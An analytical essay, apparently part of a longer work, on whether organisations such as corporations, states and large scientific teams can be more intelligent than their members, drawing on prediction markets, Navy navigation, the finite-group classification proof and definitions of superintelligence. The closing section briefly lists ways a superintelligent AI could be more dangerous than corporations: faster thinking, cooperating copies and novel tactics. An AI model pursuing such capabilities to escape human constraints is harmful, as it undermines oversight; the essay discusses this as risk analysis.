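Even leaders with good judgement need to find out what their staff know. They can use a forecasting market, in which employees trade contracts on future events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a product launches by June. If it trades at 40 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is about 40%. A manager can act on this price without knowing who traded or why, and employees can reveal bad news without having to tell their leaders in person.

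Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz examined prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed large materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). At all three companies the markets improved on the forecasts of the firm's own experts, even though few people traded, the rewards were small and some traders might have wanted to push the price towards the answer their department preferred. The markets reduced the average squared error by up to 25%, which means that the typical error was up to 13% smaller. Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, but such biases generally shrank as traders gained experience and less skilled ones dropped out.

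The companies' employees therefore knew things that the official forecasts had left out. An improvement of 13% is useful but not dramatic, so the experts can't have been missing much, at least on these questions. The questions also had to have clear answers fairly soon, or nobody could have settled the bets. A market can forecast next month's sales much more easily than it can compare two strategies when the company will only try one of them.

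Cowgill and Zitzewitz noted that businesses had been slow to use such markets for decisions despite these results. This may be partly because everyone in the company can see from a low price that a manager's launch date is unrealistic, and managers usually decide whether the market stays open.

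## Can an organisation reach a result that no single mind could?

An organisation can act on an idea that its leaders cannot judge, but somebody still has to have the idea. The human limit is the view that an organisation of humans therefore cannot reach anything beyond human thought. The usual example comes from AISafety.info, which claims that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a bending of space and time.

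### Ten thousand average physicists

The argument assumes that the central idea had to occur to one person. If nobody in a group could think of it, adding people of the same ability would only produce more failed attempts.

But even a tiny chance of success adds up over enough attempts. Suppose, as in Miles's toy model, that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and that general relativity needed an idea five standard deviations above the average. About one idea in 3.5 million would be that good. Ten thousand physicists with one idea each would have a 0.3% chance of success, but if each had a new idea every working day for a year, the chance would be about 50%. Real physicists who share the same training would do worse, because they repeat each other's ideas.

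The example also depends heavily on the word "average". There were probably fewer than two thousand academic physicists in the world in 1900, and the profession still found general relativity, because it soon included Einstein. An organisation could have hired him. The example is therefore about whether many ordinary minds can replace an exceptional one, and is little evidence about whether an organisation could surpass every human.

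Einstein worked on general relativity for nearly a decade before announcing it in 1915, according to Scientific American, and he had help. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the mathematics of curved spaces, which others had developed decades earlier, and in 1913 the two published a version of the theory with the wrong equations. Big Think argues that without his friends and colleagues Einstein's ideas would probably have gone nowhere. An essay in Fortune (2026), making a broader point about innovators, claims that somebody else would have arrived at natural selection if Darwin and Wallace had not. That is plausible, since two people did find it independently, but it is less clear that somebody else would have arrived at general relativity, because the others working on gravity before 1915 were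 mostly following different and less successful approaches.

A result can be beyond any one member of an organisation because no member could have the idea, because no member could hold the whole result in mind, or because no member could do the work in a lifetime. General relativity is at most an example of the first kind, an idea that average physicists could not have. It doesn't fit the other two, since physics students now learn the theory in a course or two and Einstein needed only part of a lifetime to develop it. Organisations usually exceed their members in the second and third ways.

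### Bringing a ship into harbour

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation teams on US Navy ships. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole team as one thinking system and argues that groups have abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from knowing their members.

One person can navigate a ship on the open sea, but Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that the calculations near land may exceed what any individual can do. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the routine on a ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, where up to ten people work out a new position about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and report the direction of each as a number. A recorder writes the numbers down and reads them aloud, and a plotter uses them to draw three lines on a chart. Another sailor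 measures the depth of the water. The senior navigators may understand everybody's job, but nobody is aware of everything happening at any moment.

Seifert and Hutchins saw surprisingly many errors on these ships, and the teams caught nearly all of them. Two lines on a chart will usually cross even if one is wrong, so the plotter always uses three. Accurate lines almost meet at a point, and a mistake in one makes the triangle between them larger. Sailors also start by taking bearings and move up to plotting them, so a plotter who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Apparently nobody planned this. Narrow jobs also cause errors, because sailors who treat a bearing as three digits on a scale often miss mistakes that they would notice if they thought about which way they were looking.

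When a ship lost its gyrocompass while entering a harbour, its navigation team had to calculate each bearing by adding four numbers: the landmark's direction relative to the ship, the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections. Doing every sum separately for three landmarks takes nine additions, but adding the heading and corrections once and reusing the total takes five. The team had only three minutes, so it mattered a great deal who added what. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that the team searched rather chaotically and then settled into a stable arrangement that looked like the work of a good designer, although each sailor had only been adapting to what seemed necessary at the time. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

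This is good evidence that a group can find a method none of its members has thought of, but much weaker evidence that none of them could have. An experienced navigator with an afternoon to work on paper would probably have found a similar arrangement, and any member could understand it afterwards.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is a better candidate for a result that no one person can hold in their head. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem lists every finite simple group: eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long, spread across more than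 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

The mathematician Daniel Gorenstein coordinated much of the work, following a sixteen-step plan that Ronan describes in *The Classification*. Gorenstein died in 1992. Plus, a mathematics magazine, reported in the 2000s that he had had the best overview of the proof and that nobody alive completely understood it.

A specialist who checked five pages a day could read the 15,000-page proof in about thirteen years, which fits within a career, although remembering it all would be harder. If its hundred authors each spent ten years on it, the proof took a thousand years of work, far more than one person could do. However, each idea in it came from an individual mathematician, so someone who thinks an organisation's intelligence is limited by that of its people can accept all of this.

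Nobody could check the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, so the mathematicians who worked on it relied on one another. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that mathematicians tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. This did not always work. Mathematicians announced the theorem in 1983, but *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (Lipton, 2018) recounts that the analysis of one class of groups was incomplete, and an 800-page manuscript on that class had never appeared in print. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004. *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Aschbacher, 2004) notes that mathematicians had found other gaps over the previous twenty years and had fixed most of them quickly. Aschbacher thought it impossible to write out such a long argument without error (*Highly complex proofs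 and implications of such proofs*, 2005).

He was right. In October 2026 Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, released the first complete computer-checked proof. Over 24 days, its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the argument as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial was in the proof of a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The proof was wrong, but the theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. A hundred people had therefore reached a correct result through a flawed argument that none of them could check in full.

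People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project that used AI to check parts of the classification, distinguishes statements that are easy to vet from those that first require someone to construct whole families of groups. The steps also have to be done in order. For one component theorem, the project produced 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before contains 458, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. If each statement in that chain took a mathematician a day, the chain would take at least 458 days, however many mathematicians worked on it.

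### Five thousand authors

In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, and the list of them and their institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages. Even if each author spent only a year on the experiments, their work would add up to more than a hundred careers.

Engineers built the magnets, programmers wrote the software that discards uninteresting collisions, and physicists estimated the background noise. Each group understood its own part far better than the others did. The leaders could explain every part in outline, but they could not vouch for all of them. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig concluded from such research that either a physicist can know a result without having most of the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

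CERN's main check was to have two detectors of different design, ATLAS and CMS, run by separate teams. Before the teams combined their data, ATLAS had measured the Higgs boson's mass as 125.4 GeV and CMS as 125.0, which agreed within their uncertainties of about 0.4 and 0.3. Checks within a single team can fail. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Well over a hundred physicists had spent months looking for a mistake, but did not find the cause, a badly connected fibre-optic cable, until the following year. Meanwhile a separate detector in the same laboratory detected nothing unusual.

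The idea of the Higgs boson came from very few people. Peter Higgs published it in 1964 in a two-page paper, and Robert Brout and François Englert had independently proposed the same mechanism in a three-page paper. It took thousands of people to find out whether they were right. This is a common division of labour in physics. Einstein predicted gravitational waves by himself in 1916, and the paper reporting their first detection a century later had about a thousand authors.

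### Knowledge in prices

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described how the price system uses far more knowledge than any one person has. Suppose a tin mine floods and the price of tin rises. A cannery switches to thinner plate, a manufacturer tries aluminium and a scrap dealer starts collecting old pipes. None of them needs to know about the mine. A central planner who wanted to save the same amount of tin would have to find out what each of them could most easily do without. Hayek thought this impossible, because much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, changes daily and never appears in statistics.

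Prices thus avoid part of the communication problem that limits organisations, because each buyer can learn most of what they need to know from one number. But the price of tin, for example, leaves out the harm a mine does to a river unless somebody makes the mine's owner pay for it, and traders who all believe the same rumour can push a price far from any sensible value.

A market is not an organisation in the sense used here, although Weyl counts markets among the existing superintelligences. Its members share some rules, such as contract law, but they do not work together. Nobody gives the scrap dealer a role, and the dealer and the cannery have no common goal. It is therefore hard to identify a goal for the market as a whole, and without one we cannot judge how intelligently it acts. A company has goals, and it mostly uses instructions instead of prices. A manager can move someone from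 sales to accounts without the two departments bidding against each other.

### Do larger teams have better ideas?

Studies of scientific papers offer indirect evidence about whether groups have ideas that individuals do not. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. These figures compare papers rather than people, so if a paper by four authors gets twice the citations of a paper by one, it gets half as many per author.

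Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans asked in 2019 what kind of contribution teams make. They used a measure of disruption based on how later papers cite an article:

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 50, 20 and 30, the article scores 0.3. A score near 1 suggests that the article made earlier work seem unnecessary, and a score near −1 suggests that it developed that work further.

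Across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, larger teams scored lower on disruption. As teams grew from one author to fifty, their papers fell by 70 percentile points in the disruption ranking. Most of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people as they moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference among more original scientists for working alone does not fully explain it. Work with a low score can still be important. An experiment on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted seventy years earlier, scored −0.58 and contributed to a Nobel Prize.

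These results fit the history of the Higgs boson, but citations cannot show that a large team was unable to have a disruptive idea. Large teams may form mainly when the idea already exists and somebody needs to build a detector. Citations also measure attention, and a paper with fifty authors has fifty people who can talk about it and cite it later. The disruption score can also mislead, since a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it. Above all, nobody knows what the members of a team would have thought of alone, or how many teams tried and published nothing. The studies therefore test neither the best-member limit nor the human limit.

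### When a group disagrees with its members

Groups can also reach conclusions that most of their members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The law requires the builder to pay if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break its terms? | Must the builder pay? |
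|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that there was a contract and that the builder broke it, while denying that the builder must pay. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Any rule that works for every combination of consistent opinions, treats all members equally and treats all questions in the same way will sometimes leave the group with contradictory or incomplete views.

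The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and applying the law to those answers to settle the third. It then orders the builder to pay, although two of its three judges think the builder should not.

This makes the court partly independent of its members, but that independence does not make it more intelligent. A court that decided by tossing a coin would also often disagree with most of its judges. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on each of the two questions, all errors are independent, and the four possible combinations of true answers are equally common. One judge reaches the right verdict 74.5% of the time. Three judges who vote on the two questions are right 80.7% of the time, and three who vote directly on the verdict are right 80.9% of the time. Both methods beat a single judge, but voting on the two questions, which can overrule the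 judges' own verdicts, has no advantage over voting on the verdict.

Philosophers dispute whether such a group is an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the main positions. Christian List thinks we cannot make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents with goals. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's rules and chain of command turn the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always begin with the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in the sense that we may describe it as if it did.

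A more practical test, proposed by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, is whether treating a group as one agent helps to predict what it does. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own goals. Compared with a forecast that nothing would change, the errors were 89% smaller when each country adopted its median vote, but 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone. A group's structure can therefore determine whether it behaves like one agent, but a country that follows its median voter doesn't necessarily choose better than that voter would.

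### Can every insight be divided?

Someone who believes that an organisation's intelligence is limited by that of its people can argue that, in all these cases, a person could take, or at least follow, each step. AISafety.info adds that an organisation can do a task only if it divides into "human-sized pieces". It is unclear whether every insight divides this way.

Checking a proof divides into small steps, even if an AI system found the proof. If thinking is a kind of calculation, having an idea would also divide into small steps, which clerks could carry out without understanding them. But a clerk adding two numbers cannot tell whether the sum brings the group closer to an answer, so an organisation whose members use their own judgement needs larger pieces. Each piece has to be small enough for somebody to understand and meaningful enough for somebody to tell whether it helps.

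Nobody has proved that every insight has pieces of this kind, or found one that certainly does not. Students learn general relativity in manageable steps, but their teachers know where the steps lead, and Einstein did not. A harder case may be the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that AI proved in November 2026. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof. If mathematicians can break it into parts that they can explain to each other, a large enough group might eventually have found it. If they can only check it line by line, that would be some evidence that people working together could not have found this proof, although they might have found a different one.

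## Are today's corporations and states superintelligent?

A superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 sense must be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, so one great proof or measurement does not make an organisation superintelligent. Arbital divides this standard into separate abilities and discusses which of them corporations have. This is more useful than asking whether corporations are like superintelligences in general, because the answer differs by ability.

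### Arbital's tests

Arbital rates corporations as strongly superhuman at work that many people can share, with Boeing's airliners as the example. No engineer could design one of these aircraft alone, so the rating fits the product as a whole, but it fits the individual design decisions less well. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the aircraft was vulnerable to such a failure. Boeing kept the design, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

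Arbital expects a corporation to do little better than its best member at work that can't be divided, such as a game of Go. The experiments on groups mostly support this, although groups beat the best individuals at the letters-to-numbers puzzle. Arbital also says that corporations have no basic advantage in speed. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* adds that no company could play great chess at one second per move. That is true of a company's people, but any company with a chess program can do it if its tools count as part of the company.

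Two further tests use the economists' idea of efficiency. A share price is efficient if nobody can reliably predict its next move from public information. A corporation's beliefs would be efficient relative to people if nobody could reliably improve on them, and its strategy would be efficient if nobody could find a better way to reach its goals. Arbital argues that corporations fail both tests, because a company's share price often falls sharply after it does something stupid, which means investors noticed a mistake that the company had missed. The forecasting markets at Google and Ford are further evidence, because employees' bets improved on the official forecasts.

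An anonymous comment on the AI Impacts article uses chess to explain efficient strategy. If a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a mistake to an amateur, the amateur should assume the move is good. Nobody has this attitude to companies. Someone who claims that a company could do 10% better by changing course might be right, and share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive. The comment concludes that corporations are not superintelligent. A reply points out that efficiency is relative, so a company might fall short of a market, which draws on many more people, but not of any one person.

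The comment's conclusion also relies on too strict a standard for superintelligence. A strategist who had a better plan than any human's nine times out of ten would be far superior to all of them, but would still fail the efficiency test the tenth time. Failing the test shows that corporations are fallible, but they could still be better than individuals.

### Is corporate strategy more like Go or like aircraft design?

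Arbital claims that corporate strategy behaves more like Go than like aircraft design, which would mean that extra people hardly improve it. It also claims that corporations often seem strategically dumber than their chief executives. If so, they are held back by failing to make full use of the leader's judgement, rather than by the judgement itself. But Arbital supports these claims with illustrations, such as how few companies use forecasting markets, rather than measurements.

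Good evidence is hard to find, partly because somebody has nearly always recommended a better strategy than the one a company chose. If there are ten possible strategies and 1,000 commentators each pick one at random, about 100 will pick the best. To show that people can see better strategies than companies do, one would have to identify those people in advance.

Share prices partly avoid this problem, since investors commit their money before anyone knows how a decision will turn out. In 2005 Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz reported that when American companies announced takeovers between 1998 and 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion in the few days around the announcements, or 12 cents for every dollar the companies spent. Investors apparently thought that some boards were making very expensive mistakes. However, without 87 of the deals, the shareholders would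 have gained overall. Investors may also have taken an offer to pay in shares as a sign that the buyer's shares were overpriced. So companies sometimes make huge decisions that outsiders immediately consider bad, but the study does not show that their usual strategy is worse than an able individual's.

Strategy seems to combine work that many people can share with judgments that are harder to divide. Before a carmaker decides whether to build a battery factory, different people can forecast demand, price the land, study the patents and talk to suppliers. This work can be divided up, as in aircraft design, and no individual could do all of it well. Somebody then has to weigh the findings against each other and bet on one view of the future, which is more like choosing a move in Go. But a board can spend months comparing plans on paper, while a Go player has limited time and can play only one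 move at a time.

The comparison with Go overstates how easily a corporation can identify its best strategists. A company of Go players could find its best player from the results of thousands of games. But suppose a good strategist makes the right choice 60% of the time and a poor one 50%. An observer would need about 190 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling the good strategist from someone tossing a coin. At three or four big decisions per career, that would take roughly 50 to 60 careers, so a company may never find out which of its strategists are good.

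A direct test would give individuals and teams of different sizes the same realistic business decisions, the same information and enough time, and measure whether larger teams decide better. Without such results, Arbital's claim is plausible but untested.

### Can a company make itself more intelligent?

According to Arbital, corporations show little interest in improving how they think and have little ability to do so, because nearly all of their thinking takes place in human brains, which they cannot redesign. When they try cruder improvements, their internal rules tend to slow them down.

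This is right about brains but too pessimistic about structure and tools, as the Indian textile mills showed when they adopted routine record-keeping. Some improvements even make later ones easier. A software company can use its own bug-tracking program to manage its work on that program. What matters is how strong this effect is. If each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size, and k is less than 1, the total gain from one improvement is:

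total gain = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the original gain doubles, and if k is 0.9, it grows tenfold. If k is 1 or more, the gain keeps growing until something else limits it. Ordinary companies are probably well below 1, or one of them would by now be far ahead of all its competitors.

Companies that develop AI may be an exception, because they can redesign the part that does the thinking. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it plausible that AI systems already help to create better training data for their successors. They also discuss whether AI could eventually speed up AI research so much that the growth rate kept rising, though they expect something to slow it at some point. If that happened inside a company, Arbital's obstacle would no longer apply to it, but the gains would come from the AI systems rather than the people who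 run them.

### Does a company have to compose music?

Muehlhauser made his point about music when Sebastian Benthall, who wrote the blog post about intelligence explosions in organisations, asked him whether Google was a superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser answered that it depended on how the words were defined. He defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and said it is why humans, and not chimpanzees or the much stronger blue whales, steer the future of the planet. He said a superhuman intelligence would have to be at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation. He thought an organisation that was better than even the median human at all of these skills would be a weird one.

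Benthall had replied that a firm rarely needs to compose music. A reader objected that what matters is the ability to learn a new skill when it is needed. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, could never have learned to play the flute, but people can, even though their distant ancestors had no flutes. Benthall answered that an organisation that needed a flute player would hire one.

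Pointing out that organisations can hire for skills they lack is a much better answer than excusing them from skills they don't use. A rich company can acquire almost any human skill within months, but only at the level of the people it hires. If it needs a flautist, for example, the playing will be only as good as the flautist it finds. Hiring can therefore make an organisation as good as the best available human in each field, which might satisfy Muehlhauser's wording. It can't make the organisation much better than the best human, which Bostrom's definition requires.

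Adding more people doesn't always help with creative work either. In a 1938 study that AI Impacts cites, groups did better than individuals at completing vocabulary tests and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Each word in a new crossword restricts the words that cross it, so several people can't easily work on different corners at once. Composing a symphony is probably hard to divide up for the same reason.

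### A definition with organisations as the yardstick

Genewein, Legg, Hutter and their colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom did. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in almost all tasks and domains of human activity. At a minimum, it should reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also be faster, perhaps ten times or more.

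Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of work, or 7,500 forty-year careers. Axiom's staff and AI agents wrote 43.1 million lines of computer-checked proof in 24 days. The experts could write as many lines in their ten years if each of them wrote 144 a year. Axiom took less than a hundredth of that time, but its project was only one task and probably did not exceed what such a group could eventually achieve.

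The experts in the definition may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues explain that otherwise people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it to do the task. They also considered calling a system superintelligent if it performs just as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because it might be even harder to meet.

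No human organisation can pass Google DeepMind's test for superintelligence without the help of later technology. The bar is the best that any well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether by using the best individual or a group of the ideal size. A real company or ministry is at most one such group, and usually a badly coordinated one, so it cannot outperform the best of them. This follows from the definition alone. Genewein and colleagues say they set the bar this high to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. That is reasonable in a report about the future of AI, but it means the definition cannot help settle whether organisations are more intelligent than their members.

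The report also mentions a lower standard, under which a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. A large state employs experts in hundreds of fields, so it comes close to this standard if it listens to them.

### What states can do, and what they fail to see

States cover a wider range of tasks than companies. The same government may run courts, forecast the weather, fund particle physics and vaccinate children. Some of the results are far beyond what any individual could achieve. In 1967 smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year. The World Health Organization coordinated a campaign by dozens of states, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. One of the campaign's best methods came from a single doctor, William Foege. When he was short of vaccine in Nigeria in 1966, he stopped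 an outbreak by vaccinating only the people around each known case. But no doctor could have found and contained every outbreak in the world alone.

The political scientist James Scott described a case of the opposite kind in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, German forestry officials who wanted a predictable supply of timber replaced mixed forests with straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. The new forests were easy to count and manage, and the first generation of trees grew very well. The second grew much worse, with losses of 20% to 30%, partly because the officials had removed the undergrowth, fallen wood and mixture of species that kept the soil fertile.

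In the 1970s Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force. The villages looked orderly and were easier to supply with schools and clinics, but the officials who laid them out often ignored what farmers knew about their soil and rainfall, and harvests suffered. In such cases, the state made worse decisions about farming than many of its own farmers would have made.

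Scott argues that a state can govern only what it can describe in a simple form, such as a map, a list of surnames or a count of trees. He called this legibility. Simplification leads to disaster when planners are sure they know better, have the power to impose their plan, and face a society too weak to resist. This resembles the hidden-profile experiments, except that officials had the power to ignore people who did speak up.

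Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they don't show how often states fail. The smallpox campaign also reduced people to reports and numbers, and could hardly have worked without them. Still, companies get a warning that states often lack, because customers can leave a company that misunderstands them, and it may go bankrupt. Villagers whom soldiers have moved cannot easily switch to paying taxes to another state. Democratic states get a similar warning from elections, but only every few years, and each vote covers all of a government's policies together.

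A superintelligence might sometimes oversimplify too, but it would not farm worse than ordinary farmers. The planned villages are therefore strong evidence against any existing state being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

### Agents without minds

In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman accepts that states are superhuman but denies that they are superintelligent. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection. Hobbes compared such creatures to a watch, whose parts together produce movement. According to Runciman, Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own, and thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. Runciman therefore calls the state an artificial agent with "superagency", because it acts on a scale that no person could, even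 though its decisions are no smarter than ours.

Runciman extends the idea to corporations, and thinks that states and corporations have more in common with robots than we might expect. Modern states and corporations work regardless of the particular people in them, which is why so many countries could copy them. Denmark and South Korea both became prosperous with the same basic design, though they have little else in common. Runciman credits states and corporations with helping to bring about what he calls the First Singularity, the past two centuries, in which life expectancy more than doubled and economies grew after millennia of near stagnation.

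Hobbes wanted a state that would work even under a foolish king. If such a state is possible, much of what it achieves cannot depend on the king's intelligence, which counts against the claim that an organisation's intelligence is limited by its leader's. But Hobbes mainly wanted to prevent civil war, and for that purpose having someone in charge matters more than having someone who decides well. A foolish king could therefore keep the peace and still choose a terrible farming policy.

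If performance is the test of intelligence, an agent that achieves more of its goals counts as more intelligent, which makes Runciman's distinction between thought and action harder to apply. We can separate the two only in tasks where a state's money and legal powers are of little use, such as forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies funded a tournament in which volunteers predicted world events. The best method of combining their forecasts was reportedly about a third more accurate than a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information. That method may explain some of the gap, but the state's analysts still had no visible advantage over a well-organised group of private citizens, which fits Runciman's view.

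Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, go further and argue that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are technologies people use to handle information, not agents. Each reduces a complicated situation to something simple enough to act on, as gross domestic product reduces a whole economy's activity to one number. Large-scale technologies are hard to think about, so people treat them as agents, much as they invent characters in stories.

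Such summaries leave things out, and the omissions can be serious. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, which made it look stable. Meanwhile, instabilities built up in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to, and led to the crisis of 2008. The banks made much the same mistake as the German foresters even though they were full of highly trained economists, so hiring cleverer people would not necessarily have prevented it.

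Farrell and colleagues point out that only people notice changes in the world, revise their picture of it and invent new goals. Without these abilities, a bureaucracy would have nothing to process. They are right, but whether an organisation has these abilities depends on whether its people count as part of it. A ministry has no goals if it consists only of its forms and procedures, but if it also includes its officials, it has all of their abilities, just as a brain has whatever its neurons contribute.

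In *AI as social technology*, a later essay, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that these institutions lack anything that can reasonably be called intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something, but credit the institutions with "collective cognition and problem solving at a historically unprecedented scale". They follow the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that people build institutions because each person can process so little information alone. Their view is consistent with the claim that organisations outperform their members, and conflicts only with the claim that organisations have minds, which a test of performance doesn't settle.

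Farrell and colleagues put language models in the same category. Shalizi (2025) describes them as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". That description is less convincing now. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has since produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and it could not have retrieved a proof that nobody had written. The comparison with bureaucracies does not depend on Shalizi's description, because an organisation can be a way of handling information whether or not a language model is something more.

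### What a resemblance can prove

People often compare corporations with superintelligent AI to make a point about danger. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) did so in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a BuzzFeed essay prompted partly by Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries. He argued that a machine that pursues one goal whatever the consequences sounds very like a modern corporation. In his view, technology billionaires imagine that AI will behave this way because they do so themselves, and have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

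In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agrees with Chiang that corporations and a future superintelligence might both pursue a narrow goal while ignoring most of what people value. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. However, Alexander rejects Chiang's conclusion, because a resemblance to corporations doesn't show whether superintelligent AI will exist or how dangerous it would be. Similarly, calling the Pentagon's budget the real black hole gives no reason to deny that black holes exist. He adds that anyone who looks for resemblances between two things will find some.

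Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which they took to be that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. That could be true whether or not AI is dangerous, and it is a fair defence of part of the essay. But Chiang also explained the fear of AI by the psychology of the people who fear it, and Alexander is right that this is not evidence about AI. He notes that the argument originally came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who was probably living in Chicago at the time, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

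The same reasoning rules out the reassuring claim that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than today's corporations. Arbital lists several reasons it might be more dangerous. Such an AI could think much faster than people can react, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and use tactics no human has imagined. Corporations are also constrained by rivals of similar size and by governments that can punish their managers personally. An executive who arranged the murder of a competitor's chief executive would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to the company.

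Arbital's other reassurance about corporations is that the people in them would refuse to do some things. Even the staff of a tobacco company might balk at a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. But such refusals protect the public only from harms that employees recognise and are unwilling to cause, and tobacco companies had no trouble finding people to sell cigarettes.
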